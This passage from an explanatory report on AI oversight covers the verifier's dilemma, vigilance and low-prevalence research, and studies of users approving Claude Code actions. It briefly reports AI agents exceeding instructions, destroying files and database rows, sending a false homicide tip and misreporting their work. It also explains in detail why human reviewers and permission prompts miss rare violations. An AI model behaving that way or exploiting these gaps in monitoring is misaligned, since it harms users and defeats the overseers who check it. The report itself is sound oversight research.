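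1/(1 + 9 × 0.77) = 12.6%,

which is a gain of about a quarter. The more detailed simulation put it at about 22%. At the limit of 8 million, the gain was less than 2%.

Small miners have the strongest incentive to skip verification. Miners don't need to check their own blocks, so a miner with 40% of the computing power checks 60% of all blocks, while one with 5% checks 95%. At the higher limit, the large miner gained about 14% by skipping verification and the small one gained between 22% and 24%.

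These figures all assume that every block is valid. The researchers also ran simulations in which 4% of blocks were invalid, so the miner who skipped verification sometimes built on a block the others rejected. The results for a miner with 10% of the computing power were as follows.

| Gas limit per block | Effect of skipping, all blocks valid | Effect of skipping, 4% of blocks invalid |
|---|---|---|
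| 8 million | Gain of less than 2% | Loss of about 5% |
| 128 million | Gain of about 22% | Gain of about 14% |

The fewer invalid blocks there are, the more a miner gains by not checking for them. Alharby and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but it follows from the break-even rule. If the gain falls linearly as invalid blocks become more common, skipping the checks stops being profitable when about 1% of blocks are invalid at the lower limit and about 10% at the higher one. The second figure is higher because each check takes about 14 times as long. Alharby and colleagues concluded that a blockchain might work better if its operators ensured that some transactions were invalid, an early form of the planted violation.

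They call their figures a worst case because they assumed that every block was full and contained only smart-contract transactions, which are slow to check. The simulation also models a kind of mining that Ethereum gave up in September 2022. The direction of the effects should hold more widely than the percentages, because it depends only on checking taking time that the checker could spend on something profitable.

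### Why a bigger reward does not help

Paying verifiers cannot solve the dilemma if they report only whether the work passed, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. In their setting, a *prover* trains a machine-learning model for a reward, and one or more *verifiers* check the work by repeating randomly chosen stages of the training. Each verifier then reports "success" or "fail". The rule for paying the prover and verifiers can depend on all the reports and on what the prover actually did.

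The theorem states that if honest checking costs anything at all, no payment rule can create a pure equilibrium in which the prover and all the verifiers are honest. In a pure equilibrium, nobody randomises and nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that such an equilibrium exists, and consider one verifier while everyone else is honest.
2. Because the prover is honest, an honest check always ends in a report of "success".
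3. The verifier could report "success" without checking. The report would be the same, so the payment would be too, and the verifier would save the cost of the check.
4. The verifier therefore does better by not checking, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

The argument holds for a payment of any size, because doubling the reward for a correct report also doubles it for a verifier who guessed correctly.

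The proof assumes that checking has a cost, that verifiers care only about their payment and that cost, and that an honest check never rejects honest work. It also assumes that the system cannot observe whether verifiers really checked, so their payment can depend on what they report but not on their effort. The theorem rules out only *pure* equilibria with complete honesty. It is compatible with the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game, in which some cheating continues and gives verifiers a reason to keep checking.

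A bonus for catching cheats runs into a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues show that in their basic design, a verifier does best by never checking if the chance of a dishonest proof is below

c/(v₊ − v₀),

where c is the cost of checking one stage, v₊ the reward for finding a cheat and v₀ the expected reward when the work passes. This is the break-even rate again, with the verifier's bonus in place of the loss L. If a check costs 2 and the bonus is 1,000, the verifier stops checking when fewer than 0.2% of proofs are dishonest. To keep the verifier interested when one proof in a million is dishonest, the bonus would have to be at least 2 million. Any fixed bonus becomes too small if cheating is rare enough.

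Verifiers may also do only part of the work. Zhao and colleagues calculated the best strategy for one of five verifiers, assuming that the other four were honest and that each verifier was supposed to check 50 stages. When every prover was honest, the fifth verifier did best by checking nothing. When a substantial share of provers cheated, checking 20 to 30 stages was enough to catch most of them, so the verifier still had a reason to stop early.

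One way around the theorem is to make verifiers report something they could learn only by checking. Zhao and colleagues do this by hiding harmless markers in the training, and other designs compare several verifiers' reports. Another way is to remove the cost of checking.

### Making the check nearly free

For some computations, whoever does the work can also produce a short cryptographic proof that the result is correct. Anyone can then check the proof with far less effort than repeating the computation, in some designs by sampling only a few bits of the proof. Such proofs bring c close to zero, and therefore the break-even rate too.

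Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer alone. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) judged the available systems unsuitable for most real applications. Many required a user to run the same function thousands of times before the proofs saved any effort, even for a task as small as multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues still called the method "extremely inefficient" for machine learning.

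Blockchains nevertheless use such proofs. In a rollup, a smart contract checks one proof that covers transactions from many users, so nobody has to rerun them all. But a16z crypto's *New paper alert* notes that some projects have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars checking one type of proof. This can look wasteful, since the people who post proofs have strong reasons to post only correct ones. The verifier's dilemma now applies, on a smaller scale, to checking the proof instead of rerunning the computation.

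A different approach lets the network settle a dispute with little computation. In the "verification game" that Jain and colleagues propose, anyone can challenge an answer, and the two sides narrow their disagreement to a step that the network can check almost instantly. Suppose a solver has multiplied two large matrices and a challenger says that one entry is wrong. The challenger publishes the running total for that entry, term by term. The solver has to point to a term where the challenger's total goes wrong, and the network checks that single multiplication and addition. For a general computation, the two sides can keep halving the disputed part, so a dispute over a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

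Someone still has to find the error first, which can mean repeating the whole computation. Jain and colleagues assume that at least one participant is willing to do this. Teutsch and Reitwießner think it unrealistic to expect anyone in a large public system to do it without pay. Their own design pays challengers to find errors that it deliberately introduces.

### What carries over to AI oversight

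The theorem's central step applies to any reviewer who can answer only "approve" or "reject". If an AI system's actions are nearly always acceptable, a reviewer who reads all of them and a reviewer who reads none will give almost the same answers. Paying more for each approval or correct answer gives neither a reason to read. The parallel with blockchains isn't exact, because careful reviewers of AI behaviour raise some false alarms. Someone who never rejects anything might therefore stand out over time, but a lazy reviewer could avoid this by rejecting a few actions at random.

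The cryptographic remedies work much less well for monitoring AI agents, because they need a question with one right answer, such as the result of a calculation. Careful people can disagree about whether an agent should have filled in a form. An agent's work may also be impossible to repeat, since the model can respond differently the second time and the website may have changed.

A proof of correct computation could show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, but not that an overseer would have accepted the output. In the case of the false homicide tip, such a proof would have confirmed that Claude wrote the tip, which was never in doubt, but it would not have supplied the missing judgement that the tip should not have been sent.

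Some AI work has a checkable answer, such as a program that must produce a specified output. An overseer can easily test the result, but the test covers only the result, so an agent that broke into a server to get the right output would pass.

Blockchains also differ from AI monitoring in having many independent checkers, which limited the damage in July 2015. About half of the network rejected the invalid block, so the first fork was over in 100 minutes. The Philadelphia tip, by contrast, went undiscovered for 72 days. Few people outside an AI developer can see what its models do in internal tests, so if the developer's own monitoring misses something, it may go unnoticed.

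A developer, however, doesn't have to rely on volunteers. It can order its staff to check and pay them for their time, and it cannot leave the job to rivals as a miner can. It can also observe some of their effort, for example by recording how long a reviewer had a transcript open, which relaxes one of the theorem's assumptions. But an open transcript is weak evidence that anyone read it, so the developer still has to find out whether its reviewers are paying attention.

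## How human attention fails when targets are rare

Reviewers who pay attention to every transcript will still miss some violations, and probably a larger share when violations are rare. Psychologists have found two separate effects. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection as a watch goes on. The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, however long the watch. An overseer who confuses the two may choose the wrong remedy, since a rest break can counter a decline over time but doesn't make violations more common.

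### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943, the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were failing to spot German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he reproduced the operators' working conditions in a laboratory. Observers watched a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

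*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports Mackworth's finding that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* adds that even highly motivated people found it hard to watch the clock for so long without making mistakes. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, and caffeine reduces it.

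It is less clear whether the same thing happens at work. Hancock, whom Hemmerich and colleagues discuss, argues that laboratory experiments create the decline by imposing dull monitoring tasks on people. But studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found declines under realistic conditions. A study of people reading mammograms (breast X-rays), however, found no loss of sensitivity over time, which Hemmerich and colleagues link to the higher stakes.

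Another possible reason is that a mammogram stays in view, whereas a double jump is over in a moment. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in the 1970s, expected no decline in detection for signals that last. The log of an AI agent's actions also stays in view, so the vigilance decrement may matter more for someone watching an agent live than for someone reading its log afterwards.

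### Why detection declines

One explanation for the decline in attention is that concentrating uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest can restore. Some studies support this, having found steeper declines on harder tasks. A rival explanation is that the task demands too little, so people get bored and their minds wander. People report more unrelated thoughts as a session goes on, and in some studies they performed better when the task was made more varied.

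In a third group of theories, the resource never runs out, but people gradually devote less of it to the task. In the opportunity-cost version, they unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing to concentrate against the benefit of thinking about something else. The overseer in the break-even rule makes a similar calculation, but with money instead of attention.

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) tested the idea that attention declines because a mental resource is exhausted. In the first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash on a screen for nine minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a zero. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each block of 90 characters. During the pause, half the students saw their score for the block and the others saw only a countdown. Between the first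 and last blocks, performance fell by 0.6 standard deviations among students who saw only the countdown, but hardly changed among those who saw their scores. In a second experiment, which lasted twice as long, performance fell by 1.1 standard deviations without scores and 0.4 with them.

Both groups rested for the same time, so a score is unlikely to have restored an exhausted resource. Robison and colleagues conclude that people had been dividing their attention between the task and other thoughts. But a third experiment, on 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from the scores. These students did better at the task overall, and an exploratory analysis suggested that feedback mainly helps people who do worse on reasoning tests. The targets were also fairly common, at one character in six.

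These theories do not specify what changes when detection declines. Someone who reports fewer double jumps may have become worse at recognising them, or may want to be surer before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. *Sensitivity* is how well an observer can tell targets from non-targets, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. A stricter criterion reduces both detections and false alarms.

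Researchers have disagreed about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes since two early studies reached opposite conclusions in 1963. A 1995 review of 42 studies by See and colleagues found that sensitivity usually fell. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many observers make almost no false alarms. If such an observer becomes more cautious, only the detections can fall, and the standard calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals and mixed in the names of other animals to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only the two kinds of animal, the criterion still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, agree that common tasks produce too few false alarms to measure sensitivity and the criterion reliably.

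Newer models add a third possibility, the lapse, in which someone fails to respond even to an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When other researchers applied the same method to a large earlier dataset, they found evidence of a stricter criterion and more lapses, but not of lower sensitivity. The stricter criterion is therefore better established than the loss of sensitivity.

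The criterion may become stricter because people's expectations change. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies. It supported the idea that people at first overestimate how common targets are, then report fewer as they learn the real rate. If so, part of the decline over time comes from people learning that targets are rare.

### Missing targets because they are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, in which people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives the lower prevalence as 2%. False alarms fell when targets were rarer.

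General inattention would not fully explain why people miss rare targets. Some researchers have mixed a common target and a rare one in the same search, so that tiredness or boredom should affect both. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people still missed the rarer one more often.

Another suggested explanation was that people notice the target but press the "absent" button out of habit. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last answer, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that other researchers could not replicate this result, and that one of the two later published evidence of the effect.

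The leading explanation, from Wolfe and Van Wert, is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before reporting a target. In several experiments, making people slow down did little to help.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms in a special session, half of them from women with cancer. The researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's ordinary work over many months, where only three or four in every 1,000 women screened would be expected to have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during ordinary work, more than twice the share they missed in the special session. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, since a special session is unlike a normal working day. But the radiologists had good reason to take their ordinary work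 seriously, so a lack of motivation is an unlikely cause.

The largest synthesis so far is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison is between low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%). Results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations.

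| Measure | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | Much stricter at low prevalence |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | No reliable change |

People could therefore tell targets from non-targets about as well as before, but were much more reluctant to report a target. This shift was larger when the gap in prevalence was wider. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so there is no evidence here that expertise protects against the effect.

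The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results and leave out weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a likelier cause, and that unpublished results would not overturn the finding. They also excluded more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

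The shift was larger in studies that told participants after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect no target. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn of their mistakes. But the radiologists had at most partial feedback and still missed far more cancers in their ordinary work.

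This seems to conflict with the finding that feedback can prevent a decline over time, possibly because the two kinds of feedback measure different things. Robison and colleagues showed students their detection rate minus their false alarm rate, so a student who never pressed the key would have scored zero. If 1% of items are targets and the feedback counts only correct answers, someone who never reports anything scores 99%.

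### Why an ideal observer would miss most rare targets

A stricter criterion can be the right response to rare targets. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion of each item can be scored. Harmless items average 0 and violations average 2, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, 2, is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer reports every item that scores above some threshold, which is the criterion.

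If F is the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and q the share of items that are violations, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

1 + ½ ln[(1 − q)F/(qM)].

When q is 50% and both errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1, halfway between the averages. As violations become rarer, a given score is more likely to come from a harmless item that looks unusually suspicious, so the best threshold rises.

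| Prevalence | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Violations caught | Harmless items reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | Equal | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | Equal | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times as high | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally attentive and skilled in every row. Among 10,000 items with 1% prevalence, a reviewer using the threshold of 3.3 catches about 10 of the 100 violations and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of 95 errors. Approving everything unread would produce 100 errors, so careful reading barely reduces the total. A reviewer who kept the threshold at 1 would catch 84 violations but raise about 1,570 false alarms.

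A high miss rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is lazy. If the employer counts all errors equally, or complains mainly about false alarms, the reviewer does well by letting most rare violations through. People's miss rates rise less than an ideal observer's as targets become rarer. An ideal observer with a sensitivity of 3 that weighs misses and false alarms equally would miss 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, as Wolfe's participants did. At 1% prevalence it would miss about half, but the participants missed 30%.

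Weighting a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm exactly offsets the 99 harmless items for every violation, so the threshold returns to 1. The reviewer then catches more violations but raises about 19 false alarms for each one caught. Greater sensitivity avoids this trade-off. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 4 would catch 80% of violations at 1% prevalence, even with misses and false alarms weighted equally, and would raise only about 8 false alarms in 10,000 items. Clearer logs might increase sensitivity, whereas telling reviewers to be careful would only move the threshold.

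This also complicates the break-even rule, in which the detection probability, d, was fixed at 80%. Suppose that the reviewer has a sensitivity of 2, a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 50. At the threshold that is best for the overseer, the reviewer catches 58% of violations when 1% of actions are violations, 31% when 0.25% are, and 17% when 0.1% are. At the old break-even rate of 0.25%, a check that costs 2 saves only about 0.8, before subtracting the cost of false alarms. As violations become rarer, checks lose value both because there are fewer violations to find and because a good reviewer reports a smaller share of them.

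### Prevalence below 1%

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis set low prevalence at between 2% and 5%, and very few studies of any kind go below 1%. Rare targets require very large experiments because, at a prevalence of 0.1% for example, someone would have to examine 20,000 items to encounter 20 targets.

The mammography study is some of the best evidence in this range because its low-prevalence condition was real screening. Caruso and colleagues also cite *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, which used target rates as low as those in critical real-world searches. They include it among the studies suggesting that the criterion keeps changing with the exact prevalence instead of switching once targets count as rare. On that evidence, an overseer should expect detection to get worse below 1%, but cannot simply extrapolate from the laboratory results to estimate how much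 worse.

Mitroff and Biggs also distinguish the overall share of items that contain any target from the frequency of one particular target. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) give the example of airport screeners, who find bottles of liquid fairly often but weapons very rarely. A reviewer of AI transcripts could likewise report minor rule-breaking every day and still be poorly prepared to notice a break-in. Anthropic's security incidents occurred at a rate of one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. No laboratory could test people at that rate, because encountering even 20 incidents would take 46 million transcripts.

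### Whether pay and motivation help

In theory, paying people to find rare targets should lower their threshold, because each miss then costs them more. In an experiment by Navalpakkam and colleagues, higher rewards for correct detections restored performance on rare targets. Won and Leber reported contradictory results, as did Clark and Gilchrist.

Hadjipanayi and colleagues had people search for three possible targets under time pressure. In one experiment the rarer targets were worth more points, and in another all targets were worth the same. Higher rewards for rarer targets led to fewer misses and faster responses, but prevalence affected performance more than reward did. The points could only be exchanged for entries to a £25 lottery, so larger payments might have had a larger effect.

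The form of payment matters as much as the amount. As with blockchain verifiers, paying for every correct answer does little to reward careful checking. A bonus for finding violations rewards it more, but encourages false alarms unless reviewers are also penalized for them. In the vigilance studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review, rewards improved performance only briefly.

Kunar and colleagues tested non-financial ways to motivate people. Participants who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer rare targets in a dull search for letters, but the pledge did not help in a search for cancers in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the mammogram task did reduce misses. The participants had no medical training, and each condition had only 20 people. Radiologists already know why their work matters, so reminding them may achieve less.

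Choosing the right people might help more than motivating them. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own experiment, 141 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Five measures, including visual memory, control of attention and performance when targets were common, explained more than half of the variation in accuracy. People who did well generally searched for longer before giving up. The students did only one laboratory task, so the result would need testing on actual oversight work.

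### From images to logs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking for a target in an image or on a screen, rather than reading code or an agent's log. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that airport screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image. A long transcript takes much longer to read, and its meaning can depend on events many pages apart. A reviewer may also not know in advance what a violation will look like. Miss rates from visual search are therefore poor estimates of how often a log reviewer would miss violations.

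The shift in criterion is more likely to carry over, because the calculation above applies to any yes-or-no decision based on uncertain evidence. Caruso and colleagues describe one example outside ordinary visual search, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. Mismatches were harder to catch when they were rare, but only if participants received feedback.

Without feedback, people can shift in the opposite direction. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, participants sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. As one category became rarer, they began to include items they would previously have left out of it. Visual search experiments without feedback have generally not produced this result, but deciding whether an agent's workaround counts as a violation may be closer to sorting than to searching. As serious violations became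 rarer, a reviewer without feedback might start reporting milder behaviour, and so raise more false alarms.

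## People approving the actions of AI agents

Many of the people who check AI agents are users with their own work to finish, rather than reviewers reading logs. A *permission prompt* shows the user what an agent is about to do, and the agent waits for approval. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, might ask permission to delete a folder or send a file to a website. By default, Claude Code asked before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

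The agent asks the user before every action that needs permission, so p is 100% and a rejection prevents the whole loss. How well this check works therefore depends almost entirely on d, the chance that a user who sees a dangerous request rejects it.

### Fatigue and complacency

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. *Automation complacency* means checking a machine less after it has been reliable. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), and one described this complacency: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

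Fatigue depends on how many prompts a user has answered and can set in even if the agent makes frequent mistakes, whereas complacency depends on the agent's record. A well-rested user can be complacent at the first prompt of the day, and a break won't help, because the agent's record is just as good afterwards. Complacency is closer to the verifier's dilemma, since the agent's good behaviour leads users to check less.

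Psychologists studied the problem long before AI agents existed. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), her central point was that the more a system can do by itself, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Someone answering permission prompts nearly always has a competing task, which is the project the agent is helping with.

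### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier reviews risky actions in the user's place and either blocks or allows them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

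The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

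The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, so combining the two would have stopped hardly more than the classifier alone: 943 commands, or 89.6%. Someone who saw only a few prompts might do better than these testers, who had to answer a long series of them.

People also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the decline, but so could complacency, because every harmless prompt also improves the agent's record. Because dangerous commands were rare, testers may also have been more reluctant to reject anything, as happens in visual search.

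Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start of the session, so neither fatigue nor the agent's track record during the session explains most of the failure. They may have brought a habit of approving from other work, or may not have cared what happened in an artificial environment.

The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same person early and late. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they will be over-represented among those who had already answered 50.

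### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic published figures on real users alongside the experiment. These users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

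Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, an overseer could not use approval rates to tell users who catch most dangerous requests from users who miss most of them. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users reject 2.9% of the harmless ones for ordinary reasons, such as having changed their minds. Users who catch 90% of the dangerous requests will then approve 97.0% of all prompts, while users who catch only 13.6% will approve 97.1%.

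The same problem affects any comparison over time. Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode gives the approval rate as 93%. Users might have become less careful since then, or Claude might have made fewer requests that deserved rejection.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything Claude proposes, but not that they would notice a dangerous command if they read prompts as carefully as plans. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas a request to run a routine test gives them little to disagree with. So users would probably reject more plans than prompts even if they read both with equal care.

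The sessions with prompts switched off are better evidence because we don't have to guess how carefully anyone was reading. Nobody approves individual actions in those sessions, so p is zero for this kind of check. Switching prompts off may still be reasonable for a user who is working on a disposable copy of a project and has little to lose.

Some users have something to lose when an agent misbehaves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105 cases, the actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen automatic approval so that they would not have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. All 290 reports involve damage, so they cannot show how often automatic approval leads to it.

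In 31 of the cases, the user did see a prompt but could not have judged the action from it, because prompts show a command and not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even a well-rested, suspicious user would have to open the script and read it. Each check then takes minutes instead of seconds, which raises c and makes users more likely to skip it.

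### Testers with nothing to lose

The main weakness of the approval rates is that they depend on how often real requests are dangerous. The 1,053-tester experiment avoids this because every tester encountered a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, so the share of rejections measures d directly.

The study's weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects. An approved command could not destroy anything they cared about, so their loss would be close to zero. Under the break-even rule, someone in that position should click "approve" without reading. Some may have reasoned that a command that deletes everything would do no harm in a test environment. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating their work, which might have made them more careful than usual.

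The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for developers who could lose their own work. It may be closer for employees whose mistakes mainly harm someone else, much as Bitcoin miners who skipped verification imposed most of the risk on other people. The objection applies less to the gap between early and late testers because both groups had equally little at stake, although people may also have become more impatient to finish.

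Anthropic has some evidence from users' real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% among flagged sessions in auto mode.

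These users had something to lose, but they chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety systems didn't flag. If auto mode sessions were more often flagged for trivial reasons, for example because they ran longer, the share of those sessions with serious harm would be lower even if the classifier prevented no harm. The result makes it harder to argue that people are much safer than the classifier once they care about the outcome, but it does not measure their detection rate.

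### Evidence from the seller

Anthropic also wanted users to accept its own product, auto mode, which lets Claude work longer without interruption. It reported that teams using auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes. An unimpressive result for human reviewers helped Anthropic's case as much as a good result for the classifier did.

This casts more doubt on the 89% than on the broad finding about people, because the classifier's score depends heavily on which commands it judges. Anthropic earlier found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions, and *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate. But the commands people judged were clearly dangerous, which would have helped them too, so their 13.6% is hard to attribute to an overly difficult test.

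The broad finding is also consistent with earlier work by people who had no commercial interest in a classifier. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research on permission prompts, mostly outside software development, which found that showing users a request does not ensure that they understand it and that users pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about AI security, accepted that constantly asking people for approval does not produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

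Anthropic does not say that the classifier is better than a careful person. In its announcement, it still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when these involve high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment shows that inattentive approval is a weak safeguard, but it did not include a group of testers who had the time, the information and a reason to check properly.

### Watching instead of approving

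People who switch off approval prompts can still oversee the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also approve more sessions automatically. New users automatically approve about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

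Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That would concentrate their attention where they have reason to suspect a problem. But people also interrupt an agent to correct its approach or add a detail, so a higher rate of interruptions doesn't mean they catch more violations. Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem in time.

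Users may also be worst at noticing the most severe failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions rather than measured detection rates, and users who had not experienced a failure rated it harder to notice than those who had. If the ratings are right, though, an overseer who judges an agent by the failures users notice will underestimate L.

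### Checking without finding the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* tested what happens when people spend minutes on a check instead of seconds. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function, which the participant could read, change, run or ask the agent about. Participants had to run a set of automatic tests before submitting their work. The researchers warned them that these tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

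The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the tests did not detect. In one of these, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, since the total should be zero.

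Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not (79%), they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
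| Checked for a specific problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six attempts involved no additional checking. The most common failure was to check without asking what could be wrong with the particular code. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work, which looked like verification in the log but left the judgement to the program that had made the mistake. Activity records would therefore be a poor way to tell whether a reviewer is doing the job. Typing and mouse movements revealed little, and participants who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

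They also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those who failed. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code after finding the fault, so this doesn't show that reviewers would find nearly twice as much if they took twice as long.

Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, and between the rounds the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They recognised the defect more often but did not check more often, as more than 90% had made some additional check in both rounds. Their average confidence barely changed. Greater familiarity with the tasks could account for some of the improvement.

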